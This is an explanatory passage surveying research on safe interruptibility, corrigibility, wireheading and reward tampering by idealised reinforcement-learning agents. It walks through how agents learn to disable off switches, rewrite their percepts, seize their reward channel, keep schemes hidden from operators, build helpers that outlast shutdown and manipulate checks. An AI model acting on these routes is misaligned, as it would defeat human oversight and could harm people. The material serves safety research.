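This is 1.75 when $\theta = 0.5$, and it falls towards 1.5 as the button becomes reliable. An agent that always takes $b$ in state 1 never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it, and its value is $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. Once $\theta$ is above 0.4, the agent has an incentive to resist interruption, because it gets more reward by staying in state 1 even though it gives up 0.1 per step.

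Orseau and Armstrong call the policy that does best under interruptions "int-optimal", and this example proves that it isn't safely interruptible in general. If the interruptions stopped, the agent could get 2, but its policy would get only 1.8, and this shortfall of 0.2 never shrinks. The ordinary optimal policy $\pi^\mu$ is trivially safely interruptible, because its shortfall is zero by definition. It continues to go to state 2, where operators keep interrupting it, so it earns less than the int-optimal policy. Designers who compared the two policies by reward would therefore choose the int-optimal one, which avoids the button.

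### Q-learning, Sarsa and a repaired Sarsa

If designers can finish training an agent before anyone needs to interrupt it, they can simply apply the interruption operator to the finished policy. The harder case is an agent that keeps learning while people supervise it. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, which keep a table of the estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards a target:

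$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning learns off-policy, since it estimates the value of the best policy while following another. Sarsa learns on-policy, so it estimates the value of the policy it follows, interruptions included.

In the example with two states, suppose both algorithms have learned that $a$ is worth 2 in state 2. Action $b$ is worth at most $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ there. Q-learning's target for taking $a$ in state 1 is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, no matter how often interruptions force $b$ at the next step. It learns from the forced actions only that $b$ is worth less than $a$ in state 2. If interruptions force $b$ half the time, Sarsa's target averages at most $1 + 0.5\,(0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1) = 1.75$. This is less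 than the 1.8 it can get by staying in state 1, so Sarsa learns to avoid the button.

A repaired version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, computes its target with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, regardless of which action the agent actually takes. In the example, this restores the target to about 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong standard for safe interruptibility, and that ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak one.

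The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The last assumption limits how fast the button can become reliable. For example, at the $n$-th visit to a state, the agent can explore at random with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ while the designers set $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$. The chance of an uninterrupted exploratory move is then at least $cc'/n$. The sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the agent tries each action infinitely often.

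With $c' = 1$, the button works 90 per cent of the time at the 100th visit to a state and 99 per cent at the 10,000th. Designers can make it 99 per cent reliable from the first visit by choosing $c' = 0.01$, but this makes the guaranteed chance of uninterrupted exploration a hundred times smaller. Another schedule in the paper sets $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$ for all states together. With $c' = 1$ and natural logarithms, the button reaches 90 per cent reliability after about 22,000 steps and 99 per cent after more than $10^{43}$.

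### An ideal agent for deterministic environments

Orseau and Armstrong describe an uncomputable agent that learns to behave optimally in every computable deterministic environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that any superintelligent agent will resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They don't use AIXI because it isn't weakly asymptotically optimal, which their definition of safe interruptibility requires. The usual version of AIXI, like their agent, plans as if nobody will replace its future actions, so its response to interruptions isn't why it fails the definition.

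Orseau and Armstrong chose an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter described in 2011. It acts optimally for the first environment, in a fixed list of all the computable deterministic ones, that fits everything it has observed. Occasionally it also acts at random for $\log t$ consecutive steps. Lattimore and Hutter's agent starts such a period at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. Orseau and Armstrong raised this to the order of $1/\sqrt{t}$, which let them set the probability that the button works to $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$ instead of $1 - 1/\log\log t$. At the millionth step, the button therefore works about 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent under the older exploration rate.

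They prove that this agent is weakly safely interruptible. Part of the proof shows that random exploration takes up little of the agent's time in the long run. In a million steps, the agent begins about 1,000 exploration periods of at most 14 steps each, so it explores for no more than about 1.4 per cent of the time, and this share keeps falling.

The rest of the proof shows that the agent settles on a good enough model. A deterministic model predicts each percept exactly, so the agent can discard it after one wrong prediction. The agent never discards the true model, and so it eventually stops moving down the list. Suppose it stopped at a model whose policy kept falling clearly short of the best one. Each time this happened, some sequence of $\tau$ actions would reveal an error in the model. To find the error at step $k$, the agent would have to start exploring, avoid interruption for $\tau$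 steps and happen to choose the right action each time. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, the probability of this is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \left(\frac{1}{\log k}\right)^{\tau} |\mathcal{A}|^{-\tau}.$$

These probabilities are tiny, but if the shortfall recurs often enough to violate the weak standard, their sum is infinite. The agent would then find the error with probability 1 and discard the model, so it cannot have settled on that model.

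In a stochastic environment, a surprising percept makes a model less likely but doesn't refute it, so the proof doesn't apply. Orseau and Armstrong don't cover this class of environments. Their results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa do allow chance, but only in finite environments where the next state depends on the current state and action alone. They also leave open whether $\theta_t$ could rise faster, and whether designers can easily repair algorithms that search directly for a good policy.

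The counterexample shows that very capable learning doesn't have to produce an incentive to resist interruption. Still, like the exploring agents that Cohen and colleagues studied, this agent will eventually disable the button by smashing the receiver for the operator's signal if it keeps getting the chance.

### What the agent sees and what interruptions leave behind

The agent may observe that someone has pressed its button, since the trigger can depend on anything in the history. The observation alone does no harm because, even when the button is down, Q-learning values the state by the reward the agent could earn from there if it chose its own actions.

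Q-learning can still learn to avoid interruptions if pressing the button changes something besides the agent's actions. If operators lock up an agent's materials after every press, as in Armstrong's example, the shortage is part of the environment, and Q-learning can learn to avoid whatever leads to it. The warehouse example is ambiguous because it depends on which robots the human carries inside. If he picks up only robots whose button he has pressed, being carried inside is a consequence of the press, but if he picks up any robot that stands still in the rain, it is a consequence of standing still, and Q-learning can learn it as one.

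*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a related problem with an agent that plans as though its button did nothing. If the agent learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it, it may "play dead" after a press. Its rewards would still depend on what the operators did next, so it might try to persuade them or gain power over them.

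The definition does not account for lasting damage. If an interruption leaves the robot in a ditch it can't get out of, the robot still meets the definition, just as the agent trapped in a pit does. For Q-learning, the assumption that every state is reachable from every other excludes such cases, but real interruptions can have permanent effects.

Orseau and Armstrong's agent learns to plan as if it won't be interrupted, so it doesn't prepare for interruptions. If operators interrupt it every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, it may start moving a stack of glass at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong would want an agent to take precautions before a scheduled interruption, and they say this may require a completely different solution. Such an agent would have to plan around the interruption without trying to prevent it.

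### When someone interrupts another agent

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses a little for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to tailgate, accepting the small penalty to keep Adam from braking. Adam's car still obeys him, but he is afraid to brake even on a snowy road.

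Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve the problem. The original definition doesn't fit either, since the best policy for each car depends on what the other one learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of the learning process. Their definition requires the agents to keep trying every combination of actions in every state. It also requires that the probability of each possible update, given the agents' current tables, the state and the actions taken, not depend on $\theta$.

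Joint action learners, which store a value for every combination of all the agents' actions, satisfy this definition if they use a rule like Q-learning. Bob's car would have separate entries for the cases where Adam's car brakes and where it doesn't. These tables quickly become very large. Ten agents with four actions each need over a million entries per state. But if Bob's car chooses its action by predicting how often Adam's car will brake, the interruptions influence it again.

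Independent learners, which store values only for their own actions, still learn from interruptions. In the counterexample, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. B currently prefers 1 but explores at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. When A chooses 0, it gets the reward only if B is not interrupted and chooses 0 while exploring. This has probability $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the probability that B is interrupted. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the result is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 when $\theta = 0.9$. A's estimate of the value of choosing 0 therefore depends on how often B is interrupted.

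El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this with a signal that tells every agent whether an interruption has affected any of them at that step. If the agents discard the affected steps, independent learners also meet the criterion. Discarding steps caused a bias in the warehouse because the rain affected both the interruption and the reward. In this model, whether an interruption occurs depends only on the state and the actions, so the remaining steps are a fair sample of the outcomes of each state and set of actions.

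### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test environments from DeepMind, including one with an off switch. In it, an agent on a grid had to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. It received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 at every step, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor had a 50 per cent chance of interrupting the agent, which then had to stay there until the episode ended. The agent could prevent this by first stepping on a button, which made its path longer.

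To see how strong the incentive was, suppose the direct path takes ten steps and the button adds four. The direct path earns 40 if nothing stops the agent and $-100$ otherwise, for an average of $-30$. Pressing the button first always earns 36. An agent that maximises reward should press the button, but a safely interruptible agent should take the direct path and accept the interruptions.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to disable the switch. As expected from Orseau and Armstrong's theory, Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. Leike and colleagues judged safety by a score that counted only uninterrupted episodes, and they acknowledge that it could be misleading if an agent knew in advance whether an interruption was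 coming.

Rainbow's success depended on a small change to its code. When the interruption cell replaced the agent's action "left" with "up", Rainbow had to learn from "up", the action it actually took. Had it learned from "left", it would have recorded that moving left from that cell often fails, a problem in the environment that it could avoid by pressing the button. So the same algorithm can pass or fail depending on whether the programmers treat the interruption as part of the agent or part of the environment.

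Another setting may matter just as much. Rainbow usually learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps at a time, which makes it partly on-policy, but Leike and colleagues turned this feature off. In the whisky test, from the same set of environments, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three-step learning. With that setting, it would probably have learned something about the off switch too. An engineer could therefore lose safe interruptibility by making a routine improvement to the algorithm.

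### Which learning rules ignore overrides

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their agents to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation doesn't hold in general. They defined a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with an extra function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. This function can describe an interruption scheme or damage to a robot's motors. Because it can depend on the entire policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network and lets it act only if satisfied.

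What matters is which next action a learning rule assumes when it estimates the value of the current one.

| Learning rule | Assumed next action | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one in the table | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the agent's own policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one the agent executes | avoids later overrides, but ignores an override of the current action |
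| Evolution strategies | none, since they use only the total reward | avoid overrides in any way that raises the total |

Virtual Sarsa is the counterexample to the earlier explanation, because it learns on-policy and still ignores overrides. The equations that define Q-learning's solution don't contain $P_A$, so changing $P_A$ can't affect the solution, as long as the agent still tries every action in every state often enough. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to overrides that depend on the whole policy.

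Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways to evade an override. An agent can move to states where the override is weaker, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from its supervisor. It can also change its policy to avoid triggering an override in its current state, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, while evolution strategies have an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to learn. In one counterexample, the override occurs only if the policy picks a certain action with probability 1, so no policy is best by its own estimates.

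*Discovering Agents* represents this arrangement with a separate variable for the action the agent executes. The agent's decision affects the next state only through that variable, which the agent can't observe when it decides.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce agents that maximise reward, and that designers can use a learning rule's false assumptions to make an agent ignore parts of its environment. This seems right, but it makes safety depend on the choice of learning rule, which designers usually make for other reasons. If they replace Q-learning with evolution strategies because the new agent earns more reward, the extra reward may come from the agent evading its supervisor.

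### No reason to keep the switch working

An agent that plans as if no one will ever interrupt it places no value on its off switch. If the warehouse robot can save a little time by driving over the cable that carries the operator's signal, a gain of 0.01 is enough reason to break the cable, since by the robot's estimate the cable does nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that such an agent wouldn't use resources to protect its button. Safe interruptibility removes the agent's incentive to sacrifice anything to disable the switch, but it does not stop the agent from destroying the switch for a small gain.

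In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that AI systems should be "corrigible", which requires more than interruptibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists their requirements, which include a tendency to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons. In 2016, MIRI, the research institute Armstrong was associated with, described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. An earlier attempt, utility indifference, was meant to make an agent indifferent to changes in its goals, whereas interruptibility concerns changes to its everyday actions.

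A single reward may not be enough to meet the rest of Soares's criteria. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that no single reward function can meet all five in every environment of a certain class, if the agent maximises the discounted sum of that reward. Q-learning does not contradict this result, because it avoids resistance by failing to maximise its reward under interruptions, and nothing in it makes the agent tend to repair safety measures. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, and claims that the method works even when the agent knows about it.

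### Deferring to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen propose a variant of AIXI that hands control to a trusted mentor, human or artificial, when it loses confidence. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from unfamiliar situations, so it avoids them, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs".

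Before each step, the agent estimates the value of continuing to act optimally by its own beliefs, on a scale where receiving a reward of $r$ forever is worth $r$. If the value is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action. Suppose the agent gives a probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever from now on. Its value is then at most

$$(1-p) - Lp = 1 - (L+1)p,$$

which is $-1$ or less when $p \ge 2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.002 is enough to bring in a mentor.

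This resembles an interruption scheme in which the mentor supplies the interruption policy. But the agent's own estimate triggers the handover, so the handover doesn't depend on an outside signal that could be blocked. The reward-maximising part of the agent also plans as if it would never hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this arrangement to be more robust than a button because a mentor can take over after an unexpected failure, but they haven't tested it in experiments.

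Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step $t$, such a period starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, these periods take up about a fifth of the agent's time around the millionth step and about 3 per cent around the billionth. The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The expected number of steps at which low confidence triggers a handover is also finite, at most

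$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The limit can still be high. For $L = 999$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, it is about 690,000 steps.

The safety theorem concerns simple events that have never happened before. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$ in the agent's history. If $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the part of the agent that maximises reward never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles the required $L$.

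This protects the off switch in a way that safe interruptibility does not. If a short program can recognise that the agent has cut the cable, and no mentor has ever cut it, the agent won't be the first to do so. If the cable breaks by itself and the agent's percepts show it, that is also a new and simple event, so a mentor gets control and may be able to repair the cable.

However, the protection weakens each time an event recurs. To cover the $n$-th occurrence, $L$ must be larger by a factor of about $n \log^2(n+1)$, or roughly 4,400 for the hundredth. If mentors regularly disconnect the cable for maintenance, the agent may eventually disconnect it too.

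Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable. It also avoids beneficial novelty, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Its mentors must act safely even in situations that other policies have created. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handover rule, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might have no way to stop the successor. They leave this problem to future work.

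## Tampering with inputs, and with the people who supply them

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had already chosen the right reward for the task. But AIXI maximises the number that arrives on its reward channel, and that number first passes through sensors, cables and often a person. An agent that can interfere with any of these can raise its reward without doing the task. AIXI's formula includes the reward it receives but not what the reward was for, so reward gained by interference counts the same as reward gained by doing the task.

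### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out how four ideal agents would behave if they could rewrite their own percepts. They call any mechanism that allows this a delusion box. A warehouse robot's delusion box might be a screen it can hold in front of its camera, or software on the camera's link that it can reprogram.

The environment then has two parts. The inner environment is the world in which the designers want the agent to work, and the box sits between that world and the agent. Each action also has two parts, $a_t = (d_t, b_t)$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $b_t$ is an action in the inner environment. If the inner environment produces the percept $\tilde e_t$, the agent receives

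$$e_t = d_t(\tilde e_t).$$

At the start, the box passes on every percept unchanged. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the program $d_t$, so nobody there can see what the agent is doing to its percepts.

The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. It can learn this without a model of itself, just as it learned about the grey cabinet. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as their arguments require.

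For an agent that seeks reward, the argument is a short calculation. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. By programming the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can expect at least $P$ per step. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect $\bar r$ when there is a box and, at the very most, 1 when there isn't. So it uses the box once

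$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that does well by honest work needs to be more certain, so with $\bar r = 0.9$ the threshold rises to about 0.91.

These are upper limits, and the agent may use the box much sooner. The calculation assumes that honest work would earn the maximum if there were no box, and that the agent must choose once and for all. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.5 per step, that the agent has 100 steps left, and that it can try the box for one step, giving up the 0.5 it would have earned from work. If the box works, the agent collects 100. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to work and collects 49.5. Never trying the box earns 50, so trying it is better if $100P + 49.5(1-P) > 50$, and a probability of 1 per cent is enough for that.

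The agent needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can leave the rest of each percept unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. It can also still act in the inner environment.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Replacing the reward with another objective doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its percepts first satisfy some goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the goal is to see a finished bridge, which takes ten steps to build but only three percepts to show. Building the bridge is worth at most $2^{-10}$. Using the box to produce the three percepts is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent uses the box whenever $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent. The more work a goal takes compared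 with the evidence needed to show it, the less the agent needs to believe in the box before using it.

A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of its hypotheses, so the agent needs about 100 errors to learn an environment with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$. But it can learn that a delusion box exists without learning the whole environment. If all the environments that contain one have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, about ten errors are enough. The agent then programs the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and never makes another mistake. Unlike the reward-seeking agent, it has to stop observing its real environment to do this.

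By contrast, the knowledge-seeking agent looks for percepts that it can't predict, because its utility rises as it rules out more hypotheses. It can't get many of these from a box that it programs itself. Every environment with a box predicts that the box will output what the agent told it to, so using the box can't rule out any of those environments or bring the combined weight of the agent's hypotheses below $2^{-10}$. Observing the inner environment can bring that weight down towards $2^{-100}$. The agent might sometimes use the box, for instance to rule out environments that don't have one, but it won't use it consistently.

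Ring and Orseau present these results as statements supported by arguments, because they don't have full proofs for all of them. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies only to a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to come to behave like it. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. But it was designed to learn, so it has no more reason to carry boxes than to take the warehouse apart. Operators who wanted a particular job done would have to give it an additional objective, which would bring back the problem of how the agent knows it has met that objective.

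### Utility computed on a model of the world

The three agents that use the box have utilities that depend only on their percepts. The obvious remedy is to make utility depend on the world instead. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defends a version of this remedy that he had set out a year earlier. The agent learns a model of its environment from its percepts and computes its utility from the state of the world in that model.

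Suppose a robot's utility is the number of loads in the warehouse. In ten steps it can either bring in five loads or program the box to show a camera image of a hundred loads. If utility depends on the image, programming the box is worth 100 and the work is worth 5. If the robot instead computes utility from a model of the world, the model will include the box and the program the robot wrote for it. In that model the warehouse is still empty, so programming the box is worth 0. Using the box would also cut the robot off from information it needs for its work.

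Hibbard traces the term "wireheading" to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar that sent current to the reward centre of its brain. He considers the delusion box a precise analogue of the bar for agents that receive a reward. He also uses himself as an example. He predicts from his model of the world that becoming a methamphetamine addict would make him stop valuing his health and the people close to him. He values these things now, so he doesn't take the drug.

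The approach requires the agent to have an accurate model of its environment. Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

This is a good answer to the problem of false predictions, but a model can predict every percept correctly without making clear which of its parts represents a load and which represents only the image of one. If the designers write the model by hand, they can label the loads themselves. Michael Cohen argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that nobody can write a good enough model of the real world by hand, so the agent has to learn one. In that case, either the designers must find the loads in a model whose structure they didn't choose, or the agent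 must learn from some signal what counts as a load.

Giving the agent a fixed reward function leads to a similar problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that such a function is a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number, and that an agent may have an incentive to tamper with the code or its output. The agent could also leave the code alone and tamper with the information that goes into it. Cohen thinks that rewriting the code is not a real problem for an agent that plans with a model, because such an agent can be given the function and need not model it as something its actions could change. He thinks the real danger is false inputs, since the agent could build other agents to supply whatever observations give the highest number.

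### Two hypotheses about what the reward tracks

When people reward an agent, they send it a message that something in the world is satisfactory. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an ideal agent that has to learn its goal from such messages. They find that no observation would let the agent separate the message from what it refers to, so it may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

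An article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains the argument with an example. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 indicating how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. After a while, everything that has happened fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the display and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera records. The designers want the agent to act on the first, because raising the number on the display requires improving the world.

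The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Because the designers wired the reward to the camera, the agent receives the number on the paper as its reward and discards the hypothesis about the display. An agent that never runs this test gets no evidence against either hypothesis.

Whether AIXI would run the test depends on how much weight it gives to the camera hypothesis and how long it has left. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and the test takes one step, in which the agent does no work. It writes a 1 on the paper. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent receives 1 per step from then on, for a total of 1,000. If the display hypothesis is true, it gets nothing for this step and goes back to work, for a total of 599.4. Without the test it expects 600. With a probability $p$ for the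 camera hypothesis, the agent runs the test if

$$1000p + 599.4\,(1-p) > 600,$$

which means $p$ above about 0.0015. It therefore runs the test if the camera hypothesis takes up to nine more bits to describe than the other, but not if it takes ten. With only ten steps left, $p$ would have to exceed 0.13, and with a single step left, 0.6.

### From the signal to the operators

After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep the paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera for as long as possible. People can see the paper and take it away, whereas in the delusion box example nobody could see what the agent had done, so nobody would interfere.

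Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, and at each step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody removes the paper for good, leaving the agent with a reward of 0. It then expects a total reward of about 632 instead of 1,000, so it would give up as much as 368 to prevent this. If it posts a guard and the chance falls to one in a million per step, it still expects to lose about 0.5, so a second guard is worth having too. More precautions can reduce the loss but never quite to zero, and since the agent already receives the maximum reward, it has no better use for spare resources.

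The Conversation article lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera. The agent can always make the camera a little safer by using more energy, so people would have to compete with it for all the energy on Earth. In this argument, the agent removes people, or deprives them of what they need to live, because they can cut off its reward and because they use energy, not because it wishes to harm them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, similarly describe an agent's incentive to gain power of any kind so that it can intervene in its own reward.

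The agent's attitude to its off switch makes little difference here. AIXI loses no reward if an operator pauses it and leaves the paper in place, but it loses nearly all its reward if someone removes the paper, even without touching the switch. Cohen's essay also considers an agent that, like a safely interruptible one, plans as though nobody will press its off button. Any scheme it has for seizing control of the reward must still stay hidden until people can't stop it, and the scheme would be weaker if it needed the agent's continued attention. The agent might therefore set up a helper that keeps securing the reward channel after the agent is off, so the operators would be free to press the button but it would make no difference.

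### The six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in the essay:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large prior bias against the hypothesis that reward tracks the physical signal.
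4. An experiment that separates this hypothesis from the intended one is possible and costs little according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

AIXI's hypothesis class and planning formula satisfy the first two conditions almost by definition. In the calculation above, the third depends on the number of extra bits and the fourth on the number of steps left. The last two concern the world around the agent, including how much of it the agent's actions can affect. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) includes this condition explicitly, saying that capable agents would probably see an incentive to escape oversight and to use force to keep control of their reward,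 if their actions make such an outcome possible.

Cohen thinks assumptions 2, 3 and 4 are the most likely to fail. He gave a 40 per cent chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40 per cent of very advanced agents, a 25 per cent chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35 per cent of them, and a 30 per cent chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30 per cent. He deliberately made these figures generous to optimists. They are his own judgements and don't follow from the formal argument.

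He gives a case in which assumption 3 fails. An agent that has only seen chessboards can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. The rival hypothesis has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. This takes far more than ten extra bits, so by the calculation above the agent wouldn't test it. Cohen doubts that this offers much protection in practice, because most economically useful work requires an agent to model the real world. Once the agent has that model, specifying the memory cell takes few extra bits.

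Assumption 2 fails for some deliberately cautious designs. Cohen mentions a pessimistic agent that he constructed, and quantilizers, which choose among actions a human might plausibly take instead of searching for the best action. He suspects that quantilizers can't become very capable. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which hands control to a mentor when it loses confidence, is similar to these designs because it avoids the unfamiliar experiment that would reveal how its reward works.

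### Do agents aim at reward at all?

The most fundamental objection to the argument comes from two contributors to the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, who write as TurnTrout and Quintin. They hold that training with reward doesn't have to produce an agent that seeks reward, because a reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Humans also learn partly by reinforcement, and most don't spend their lives trying to maximise their dopamine.

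Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well in any other way. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To play well, it must try things, see what brings reward, and do more of that. One objector answers that a person starts with an idea of what counts as success and revises it for each game. Cohen considers this the same strategy in different words. He thinks an agent that found it useful in games would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. On dopamine, he argues that humans are not trained by reinforcement alone, because much of what they want is innate. Many people, for example, remember being attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded it.

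A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay thought this reply missed the point. The objectors probably accept that an advanced agent would form the hypothesis about the signal, but ask whether its goals would lead it to act on that hypothesis. A monk may realise that narcotics would feel more intensely rewarding than any meditation, but decide against them because he also realises that taking them would shift his goals towards them. Hibbard reasons similarly about methamphetamine.

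The commenter seems to be right about trained systems, because showing that an agent must be able to pursue reward in a new game doesn't show that it pursues reward above everything else. But the objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which has no goal other than reward and can't acquire one. Once AIXI has formed the hypothesis, it acts on it through the $\arg\max$ in its formula.

### Watching the agent more closely

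Cohen expects that having a human approve every action, to catch the agent before it takes over its reward channel, would add very little safety. The agent would have to find a plan made up of actions that don't look suspicious, but any plan to gain a great deal of power would have to go unnoticed for a while anyway.

Replacing rewards with better information has limits too. Suppose a labeller estimates how good the world would be after various sequences of actions and observations, including imaginary ones. In one sequence, the agent has secretly started other programs that serve its interests and keep its observations looking normal. The labeller can't tell and gives a high score. The agent learns from such labels that a situation is good if it would look good to a person who saw only the agent's actions and observations, so it acquires an incentive to bring about situations that would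 look good to that person.

A more promising check is to inspect the agent's forecasts. If operators never give a reward above 0.9, an agent whose model predicts a reward of 1 must expect to interfere with the channel, and the operators can shut it down before it acts. This works as long as the agent isn't trying to avoid the check. If the designers train it to choose only plans that pass the check, the check becomes another part of the environment that the agent can manipulate, like the camera. So the check is more useful for deciding whether to stop a project than for training the agent.

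### An agent in a sealed room

Assumptions 4 and 5 fail if the agent cares only about the near future and can't affect anything beyond its immediate surroundings during that time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. Like AIXI, BoMAI is uncomputable in practice. It is meant to show that an extremely capable agent need not seek power over the outside world.

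BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It runs in episodes of $m$ steps and chooses each action to maximise the reward for the current episode only. The operator can press a button to leave. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

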